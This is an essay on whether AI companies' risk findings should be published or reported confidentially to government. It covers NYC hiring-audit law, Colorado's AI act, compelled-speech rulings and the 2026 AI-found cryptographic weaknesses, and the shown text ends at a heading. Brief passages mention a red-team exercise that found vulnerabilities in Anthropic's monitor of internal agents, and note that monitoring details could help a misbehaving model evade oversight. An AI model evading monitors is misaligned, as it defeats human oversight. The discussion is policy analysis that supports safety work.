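# Public Disclosure or Confidential Reporting to Government: A Disagreement Among AI Advocates

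## The two groups of advocates and what they want disclosed

Companies that build artificial intelligence systems know more about them than outsiders do, because they hold the test results, the records of failures and the internal estimates of risk. Since about 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have started to require these companies to share some of this information. Most campaigners want the companies to share more, but disagree about who should receive the information.

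Under public disclosure, a company or agency must publish information so that anyone can read it, compare it with what other companies publish, and challenge it. Under confidential reporting, a company gives the information to a government body, and the law or ordinary practice keeps it from everyone else. Many schemes mix the two through tiered disclosure, which gives each audience a different amount of detail about the same matter. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, some reports are public and others are confidential.

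Advocates' views on disclosure depend largely on which harms they worry about. Harms advocates are groups and researchers who work on injuries that AI causes now, such as discrimination, surveillance and abuses of consumers or workers. They tend to want disclosures that affected people can read and use. Safety advocates work on catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and they often accept confidential reports where publication could help an attacker. These labels are used here for convenience, and few of the organisations would apply either one to themselves.

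### Who the advocates are

Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology, argued for openness in June 2023, after a US federal agency asked how to hold AI companies to account. The institute wrote in its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023) that "public access is crucial for the success of an accountability regime". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, has been more specific. Its *AI Legislation Scorecard* (Williams, 2024) lists what a good AI bill should contain. EPIC would make developers, and the organisations that use their systems, post "a plain-language summary" of required audits and impact assessments on their own websites and in a central repository. People affected by an important automated decision would also get an explanation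 of how the system reached it.

The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, asks for independent audits and for people to be told when an algorithm is judging them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), the research behind those requests, also recommends "mandated disclosure of key components of audit findings for peer review". Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry, objected in 2026 to an unpublished White House framework for reviewing new models. Ibrahim said the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" that companies meet or miss.

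On the safety side, the research centre GovAI made an early proposal for a voluntary pilot in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. AI companies would tell the British government how capable their new models were and how much computing power they had used. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, wants "regular, sustained, and confidential federal visibility" into how far companies have automated their own AI research. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers file every quarter, and within four business days of any material change. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, compares companies on their promises to warn governments. According to its *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic firmly promises that it "will notify a relevant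 U.S. Government entity" if a model needs protections above a set level, while Google DeepMind only "aims to share" information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives wording of that kind half marks, because "may" and "aim to" commit a company to very little.

### Five possible audiences

There are other options between publication and secrecy. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that different readers need different information because they have different decisions to make.

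A developer that keeps a finding to itself can still fix the problem, and only its engineers can do so directly, by retraining the model, blocking a use or holding back a release. But outsiders can't tell whether they did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote for the state's governor, draws a parallel with oil and tobacco. Exxon's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

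An independent evaluator can check a developer's claims against the systems themselves. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But an evaluator needs the company's permission and cannot compel it to do anything. METR acknowledged these limits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which says its staff had a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by the report's conclusions, but comparison between companies is a large part of what readers want from public disclosure.

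A government agency can demand documents, fine a company for lying and, if the legislature allows, stop a release. ARI would let senior officials halt development or deployment in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. An agency can also compare companies' reports without showing them to competitors. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write that to be useful, an agency needs secure systems, technical competence, independence, and legal power with the staff to use it. They concede that governments still have to build much of this.

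Vetted researchers may know things that an agency doesn't. For example, a virologist can judge whether a model's advice about a virus is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose sharing findings about risks and safeguards with outside experts and rival developers, but not with the general public. Only government would receive details of how a company builds its models.

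Only public disclosure reaches the people a system has already hurt. It also reaches reporters, voters and the staff of rival companies, who might copy a good safety practice they read about. The California group noted that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to spot harm from a technology, and concluded that policy "should often prioritize public-facing transparency".

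### The argument for publishing

The central idea is contestability, the ability of affected people or those acting for them to challenge a system or claims about it. Nobody can contest a decision without knowing that a system made it. Data & Society warned that trade-secret protections already make it hard for a victim to prove in court that an AI system caused the harm. Even a poor evaluation is useful once it is public, because outsiders can point to cases the developer did not think to test.

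Data & Society argued that an agency that deals only with developers risks becoming "fully dependent upon the developer for defining and measuring impacts". The agency may also do nothing because it lacks money or interest, and if it holds the only copy of a report, nobody outside can see that it has failed to act. Publication lets other people act when officials don't. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Transparency's AI Problem* discusses an especially acute case, automated decisions in criminal law enforcement, where vendors' assurances of fairness have not satisfied the affected communities and people want a say in the policy itself.

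Public disclosure has no effect until somebody uses what is published, an objection some harms advocates raise themselves. Researchers at the AI Now Institute have complained that audits put the main burden of accountability on "those with the fewest resources". The California group addressed a related worry, "transparency washing", meaning disclosure that changes nothing. It answered that public information at least lets governments, media and researchers work on the same facts. That seems right, but it assumes that some of them have time to do so. EPIC prefers a stronger remedy that pairs disclosure with a right to sue.

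### The argument for confidentiality

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) gave the standard definition of an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The plainest type is the data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Bostrom also described the attention hazard, in which the facts are already available and the danger lies in pointing an attacker towards the most useful ones. This weakens the argument that publishing something is harmless because it is already on the internet. Bostrom also noted that clumsy suppression often backfires, and gave the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

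There are also security and commercial reasons to keep some information confidential. A full public account of how a company monitors its AI agents would help anyone trying to evade the monitors, including a misbehaving model. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) add that figures on how much computing power a company devotes to its own research could reveal its strategy and push competitors to speed up. They propose publishing summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties.

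The argument from candour is perhaps the strongest, because it applies even when outsiders could do no harm with the information. A company that expects its report to appear in the newspapers or in a lawsuit has a reason to make it vague. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously. Aviation addresses the problem with a confidential system, run by NASA for the Federal Aviation Administration, that collects reports of safety incidents. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, has proposed a voluntary hub for AI incidents on that model, covering dangerous capabilities as well as harms that have already happened. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara recommends trying out safe harbours, which shield a company from some legal consequences of what it reports, to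 get earlier and franker accounts.

Kolt and colleagues accept that attackers could intercept confidential reports, that the intended readers could misuse them, and that an agency might lack the capacity to respond. The California group doubted the value of secrecy more generally. They wrote that experience in computer security suggests "security through obscurity" will not work for AI, and that companies can describe risks in general terms without revealing much. For specific vulnerabilities, however, the group wanted advance notice to those who can fix them.

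Confidential reporting also needs a legal basis, because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents held by a US federal agency, and states have similar laws for their own agencies. Agencies can refuse requests under exemptions, such as those for trade secrets and national security, and legislators can add exemptions for particular kinds of documents. ARI relies on the federal exemptions to protect trade secrets in the quarterly filings it proposes.

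### Two findings compared

Suppose an auditor discovers that a hiring tool rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones, and a tester elsewhere discovers that a new model gives serious help to someone trying to make a pathogen. Both findings are true, and neither company wants its own made public.

Publishing the hiring result helps mainly by reaching people whom no agency could easily find. A 58-year-old applicant who receives a form rejection has no way of knowing that software was involved. Once the audit is public, that applicant can complain, a lawyer can look for others in the same position, and an employer shopping for software can choose a different tool. This works only if the published version includes details such as rejection rates by age and the name of the tool. Publication would embarrass the vendor and perhaps reveal a little of its method, but it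 can leave out applicants' personal records and is unlikely to make anyone more dangerous.

The pathogen finding is nearly the opposite case. Everyone is at risk, but there is no decision to appeal, and almost the only people who can act on the information are the developer's engineers, biosecurity officials, and specialists who can judge whether the model's help is real. Publication would reach very few other people who could help, and it may reach an attacker. The evidence that Kolt and colleagues want developers to report includes a model's ability to identify the most hazardous and accessible agents, or to explain how to acquire one. A report that includes the model's answers is close to a pure data hazard, and even without them it can still be an attention hazard, because an attacker could learn from it which model to try.

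The public still has a claim to some of this information, including whether the company tested for this danger, whether the model crossed the company's own threshold, and what the company did next. These facts help readers judge the company without showing anyone how to cause harm. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the policy analyst Dean Ball made the same distinction in Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They would tell the public that a company had reached a major new capability, without saying how, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Software flaws are harder to sort because the same published detail helps both attackers and the people who have to install the patch.

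### Advocates who cross the line

Kokotajlo worries about catastrophe and still wants the public told. In their article, he and Ball warn that knowledge of very powerful systems could end up confined to companies and "the upper echelon of the American government", which they consider incompatible with a republic. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that the public deserves to hear about new capabilities closer to when companies notice them, so that it can prepare. He also insisted that findings about biological weapons reach biosecurity experts and officials immediately.

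METR's Ajeya Cotra goes further, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She argues that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public, because they find it legally and socially awkward to share details in private. Outside scientists also need the evidence to help set standards, and readers need it to tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, wants the most disclosure. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes its plan as letting everyone see more or less anything that an AI researcher can see. Charnock, Williams and colleagues, several of them at GovAI, want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, with companies having only a narrow right to redact them.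 Although ARI proposes confidential filings, it also wants the government to publish every developer's safety framework in a public catalogue.

Some harms advocates also support reporting to government. EPIC has testified for a New York bill that would have companies send their audit reports to regulators, though the bill also lets New Yorkers sue. Under Data & Society's plan, developers would submit their assessments to a federal agency, which would then make "aspects" of them public. Some campaigns also include people from well outside either group. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations had jointly asked for the document that Ibrahim complained about.

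In very few texts does one side criticise the other on this point, so the split is partly an inference from positions that each group has taken on particular bills and proposals. Ibrahim criticised the White House and the companies, and Kolt and colleagues discuss information hazards without naming any opponent. A contributor to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, summarised a sample of the 2023 comments to the federal government and listed disagreements about mandatory audits, licensing and which agency should regulate, but not about who should read the results.

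*AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) comes closest to a direct attack on the safety advocates' position. Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project on AI disclosure at the Social Science Research Council, reject both runaway superintelligence and the capability thresholds that safety advocates favour as a basis for corporate reporting. They want AI companies to report material risks and incidents in public filings, as listed companies do for investors. But they mostly dispute which risks belong in the filings, and they barely discuss whether some findings are too dangerous to publish.

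## New York City's published bias audits of hiring software

New York City has tried public disclosure on much the same problem as the hiring tool described above. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, bars employers from using software to screen candidates unless they post the results of a bias audit online. The law relies almost entirely on public disclosure, since anyone can read the posted results and employers don't have to file the audit with the city. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, so there has been time to see whether people read the results.

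### What employers have to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score or classify people and that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion in hiring or promotion. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, excludes tools that only search a bank of CVs or invite people to apply.

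An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. Auditors don't count as independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped build or distribute the tool, or have a financial stake in either company. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The employer then publishes a summary on the jobs section of its website, or links to one there. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know, and the results for each group. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city which characteristics the tool will assess, ten business days before using it. A general notice on the employer's website is enough.

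Anyone can complain by phone or online, and the city asks complainants for the name and type of the tool. Candidates may struggle to provide these, because an employer that has posted nothing has probably not told them what its software is called. The law firm Fisher Phillips puts the fine at $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 after that, with each day of unlawful use counted as a separate violation. Gibson Dunn's *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) describes a city penalty schedule that starts at $375.

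Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on audit findings, so an employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups can publish the result and keep using the software. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles those claims.

### The impact ratio

The main number in each summary is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selected, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants in one group and 40 of 200 in another, the selection rates are 30 per cent and 20 per cent, and the second group's impact ratio is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67.

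Readers usually compare the ratio with 0.8 because, under a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.67 would therefore be a warning sign, but not proof of discrimination, since the federal agency that enforces employment law calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 sets no passing mark. The ratio also can't show why the rates differ or whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

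Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for everyone assessed. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), a study led by researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues object that employers set their own cut-offs instead of using the median. If 100 people in each of two groups of 200 score above the median, the published ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those come from the first group, the interview rates are 8 per cent and 2 per cent, a ratio of 0.25.

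Missing data can distort the result just as badly. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to guess. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these unknown applicants could move each ratio. Suppose the tool in the first example also assessed 50 people of unknown race, all of whom belonged to the second group. If the tool rejected them all, that group's rate would fall to 40 out of 250, or 16 per cent. If it selected them all, the rate would rise to 90 out of 250, or 36 per cent. With the first group's rate still at 30 per cent, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. When the researchers applied this method to the real audits, they found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption behind this figure is unlikely to hold in practice. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same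 mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure dropped to 28 per cent.

The law also requires auditors to report on sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not on disability, pregnancy or age. Auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The 58-year-old applicant from the previous section could therefore find nothing about age bias in the summary, even if the employer followed every rule.

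### What employers posted

In 2024 Wright and colleagues published *Null Compliance*, a systematic search of employers' websites for audits and notices. It is usually cited as finding 18 posted audits among 391 employers. A summary by Gerchick and colleagues gives 13 unique audit reports and 13 notices, which would fit if some employers had posted the same report. Both audit counts are very small given how widely employers use hiring software.

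Wright and colleagues were careful not to read the missing audits as mass law-breaking. Employers decide for themselves whether their software "substantially assists" a decision, and one that decides it doesn't has nothing to post. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, has read it narrowly, or doesn't use such tools. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". It is probably the most damaging finding about the law, worse than the weak statistics, because the purpose of publication is to let outsiders check.

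Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on a longer search, and by November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 separate audits. About 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had posted an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though some of that software surely falls outside the law.

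The reports varied in quality. The law requires disclosure of the date on which the employer first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find it in 86 per cent of the audits. About a sixth of the reports relied on test data instead of real applicants, which the rules allow when there are too few real ones. In at least one case the auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator, so they couldn't be used to assess the tool. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old figures disappeared.

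Employers can also share an audit that pools data from several companies. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue with many identical numbers, and the researchers thought it likely that the audits came from the same analysis. A JetBlue applicant who wanted to know how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants often couldn't find out.

Even so, some of the published results were unfavorable. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of their audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in a breakdown by race or by race and sex together. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, but each audit contains many ratios, so that overall figure can hide a low ratio in an individual audit. Employers with worse figures may not have posted at all.

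### Who used the audits

Those low ratios give a rejected candidate or a lawyer something specific to challenge, as contestability requires. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that represents employers, warned in *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* that posted results could expose employers to discrimination suits. But Gerchick and colleagues describe no lawsuit, union campaign or candidate's complaint that grew out of a posted audit. Journalists wrote about the law hopefully at first, and later reported that it had "largely failed".

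Researchers were the main users of the published audits. The ACLU-led team put its list of audits online, and the city came to rely on this kind of work for enforcement. When the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checked 32 companies, it took their names from publications by the ACLU and Cornell University.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarise it in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in the ACLU-led study, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement. By their account, the city found hardly any problems at the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations involving the quality of the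 audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting.

The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's helpline to try to complain. Most of the calls never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department received very few complaints and never looked into why. The low number is nearly useless as evidence, because candidates may have been content, may never have heard of the law, or may have tried to complain and failed.

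DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than answer complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly and to borrow technical expertise from another city office. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. When the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) reviewed employment rules on AI in August 2026, the New York development they highlighted was still the Comptroller's audit.

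Publishing the audits did lead to scrutiny, but from people paid to do it, and the city used only part of what they found. Ordinary job candidates gained very little. This supports a complaint among harms advocates that audits leave the work of accountability to the people with the least time for it.

### What critics would change

Some of the criticism comes from people in the auditing business. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to help employers comply with Local Law 144, and their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports serious problems with the law's data requirements and metrics. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could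 therefore reach different results on the same tool.

Defenders of public disclosure can answer that the city ran its audit requirement badly. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and the agency to put every audit on one public website and keep the old versions. The United States already has a public register of factories' toxic releases, and the EU is building one for high-risk AI systems. A register would make missing audits easier to spot, but it would still omit employers that think the law doesn't apply to them, so the definition of a covered tool matters at least as much as the register. The researchers also ask for penalties that the agency visibly enforces, and for audits that cover more groups and show the uncertainty from missing data.

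Local Law 144 requires publication but gives affected people no say in the audit. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, recommended in 2022 that the people most likely to be harmed by a system take a direct part in auditing it, alongside mandatory publication. Job seekers with disabilities, for instance, might have asked why the audit doesn't mention them. Participation would cost more and take longer, and someone would have to choose who speaks for millions of applicants, but it would at least give people other than the employer and its auditor a say in what to measure.

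### Colorado tells the individual

Colorado first passed a broader law than New York City's but ended up with a different kind of disclosure. Its 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems, run risk-management programmes and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, asked a federal court to block the act, arguing among other claims that it violated the First Amendment by compelling speech (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

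The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. This was its first intervention in a lawsuit against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) explains that the department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection; its argument wasn't about disclosure. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

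Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, four days later, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lawsuit hurried them. The 2024 act never took effect. The new law dropped its risk programmes, impact assessments and duty of care, among other provisions (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The remaining requirements are mostly for disclosure to individuals. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must tell people when they are dealing with a covered system in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. The attorney general enforces the law, but until 2030 must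 first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The act gives individuals no new right to sue.

This informs affected people without publishing anything, and in some ways it serves them better than New York's approach. A rejected applicant in Colorado will learn that software was involved and can challenge the decision. But that applicant won't see how the tool treated everyone else, and one rejection rarely reveals a pattern. New York's applicants can see the pattern, at least in principle, but have no means of appeal. EPIC's checklist for a good AI bill, discussed earlier, includes both.

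Colorado's replacement for its AI Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). For a hearing on 26 October 2026, Crenshaw submitted *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asking for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

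### Compelled speech

Under the First Amendment, the government generally can't force people or companies to express opinions. Courts more readily accept laws that require a business to state plain facts about what it sells. Disputes over disclosure laws are therefore partly about whether the laws require facts or opinions.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a California law that made large social media companies report to the state's attorney general on their terms of service and content moderation. California argued that the reports were factual. The court disagreed, because explaining how a company defines a category such as hate speech means taking a position on a controversial subject. Law professor Eric Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) explains that the judges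 applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, and found that the state had demanded more than it needed.

The court also suggested what California could have asked for. MediaPost's *Court Sides With Musk* quotes the opinion as saying that a company might have to disclose whether it moderates certain categories of speech without defining them, or hand over a sample of deleted posts without saying why it deleted them.

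By that standard a hiring audit looks fairly safe. An impact ratio is calculated from counts of applicants, and the employer doesn't have to offer an opinion about it. An assessment of whether a system risks "algorithmic discrimination", which the first Colorado act called for, is closer to an opinion and so easier to attack. xAI has had some trouble challenging a more factual law, California's requirement that developers disclose information about their training data. Jenner & Block report that the trial court refused to block the law during the case, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

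In August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a version of an argument safety advocates might make, that confidential reports avoid the problem because a company writing only to a regulator isn't saying anything in public. The opinion, available on FindLaw, concerns a California law that required online businesses to write an impact assessment for any service that children were likely to use. The state pointed out that the assessments were confidential, but according to Business2Community, the court held that the requirement compelled speech anyway, because businesses had "to opine on potential harm to children".

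The decision could affect many other laws because, according to the National Law Review, most state privacy statutes require some kind of risk assessment. Privacy advocates read the decision more narrowly. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024) traces the problem to making companies judge whether their use of data might lead children to harmful content. On that reading, a requirement to assess something other than speech could survive.

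In both cases, the court cared much more about what the company was required to say than about who would read it. None of the alternatives it suggested in *X Corp.* involved keeping the reports private. A law that makes a developer report test results would probably hold up better in court than one that makes it give its opinion of the danger, whether the report is published or sent to a regulator. But these were early rulings on whether to block the laws during litigation, and they come from a single appeals court. Colorado is in a different circuit, so its judges don't have to follow them.

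## Security weaknesses found by AI in 2026, one published and one reported privately

Publishing weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private and proves who sent it, is riskier than publishing New York's hiring audits, which contained nothing an attacker could use. It can help thieves and spies as well as the engineers who have to fix the weaknesses. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack, found with its Claude model, on HAWK, an experimental scheme that nobody had put into use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they didn't name the affected algorithms or explain their methods.

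### The usual procedure for software flaws

Security researchers have a process for publishing flaws safely, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a fix and sends it to customers. The finder then publishes a description, so that other researchers can check the fix and customers learn why they should install it.

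The finder usually sets a deadline at the start, after which they are free to publish the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, normally allows 90 days. Without the prospect of publication, a company could ignore the report, since repairs cost money and the public wouldn't know about the flaw.

The routine gets harder when many companies have to act together. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and it affected many vendors. The vendors met in secret and released their fixes on the same day in July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate in public for a month, while users installed the fixes. Some guessed the flaw anyway, and the details were online within two weeks.

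Governments have started to require some private notices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act have had to give an early warning of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). This deadline would not apply to a weakness that nobody has yet exploited.

### HAWK

A digital signature lets a browser check that a website is genuine. A large enough quantum computer would break most signatures in use today, though nobody has built one that large yet. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore been running a public competition for replacements. One of the candidates was HAWK, whose designers included researchers at Leiden University and at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*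 (2026).

NIST publishes the candidates so that anyone can attack them before products depend on them. Researchers had already broken one candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. Another, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the human part as mostly project management, done by a researcher who wasn't an expert in that branch of cryptography. The larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to attack, but restoring the original level of security would have required doubling the length of its keys, which would have removed many of the reasons for choosing it.

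Anthropic followed the usual routine. It sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the full method with working code and announced the finding on NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

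Publication worked well, but HAWK was an easy case because no product used it. There were no signatures to forge and no customers to protect while engineers wrote a repair. Anthropic recognised this and ended its July post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with "an immediate real-world impact". It said that academia, government and industry would all need to help answer.

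### What the companies and governments announced in December

The question became practical within months. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on the mathematics behind the new quantum-resistant standards, which are meant to replace much of today's cryptography. Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that outside cryptographers soon judged the work interesting but no threat to anything in use. A warning about something else followed two days later.

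On 2 December the NSA, the US codebreaking and eavesdropping agency, and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant methods, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*. Eight technology companies endorsed the faster timetable. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning was "quite rare".

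Britain confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that it was new and valid, that it concerned algorithms in use, and that it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published papers. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the British had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms and said that questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA".

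The companies gave a few more details on 5 December in a joint statement with OpenAI, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses "in recent months, while testing unreleased models". The flaws are in the mathematics itself and don't affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks.

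### A flaw that no single company can repair

A cryptographic algorithm is a published method that thousands of products use. A product's maker can fix a mistake in its own code, but if the algorithm itself is weak, everyone who uses it has to switch to a different one, and the devices at both ends of a connection have to support the new one. A browser can update itself overnight, but a payment terminal or a power station controller may need a technician to update it or may have to be replaced.

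Britain's timetable gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems, and the cyber agency didn't shorten it after the discovery. Whitehouse noted that quantum-resistant encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. People with up-to-date devices will mostly get the rest automatically. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Few hospitals or local councils have comparable engineering staff. New encryption can't protect messages an adversary has already recorded, because the adversary can keep them until an attack becomes practical.

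A 90-day deadline makes little sense here, since most users would still be exposed when it expired. But waiting until the last old machine is gone could take decades. As a compromise, the companies could name the algorithms but keep the method secret, so that engineers would know which systems to replace first.

Naming the target might help an attacker more than it once did. Bostrom called this kind of information hazard an attention hazard, and the HAWK case suggests how large it could be: once a researcher had chosen the target, a model needed only 60 hours and $100,000 to find the attack. However, the algorithms that protect most of the internet are obvious targets anyway. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods, some of them widely used to secure websites, and within days a specialist had published a guess based on which algorithms the agency flagged.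 Withholding the names has probably gained some time, though perhaps not much.

### Two proposals from 2024

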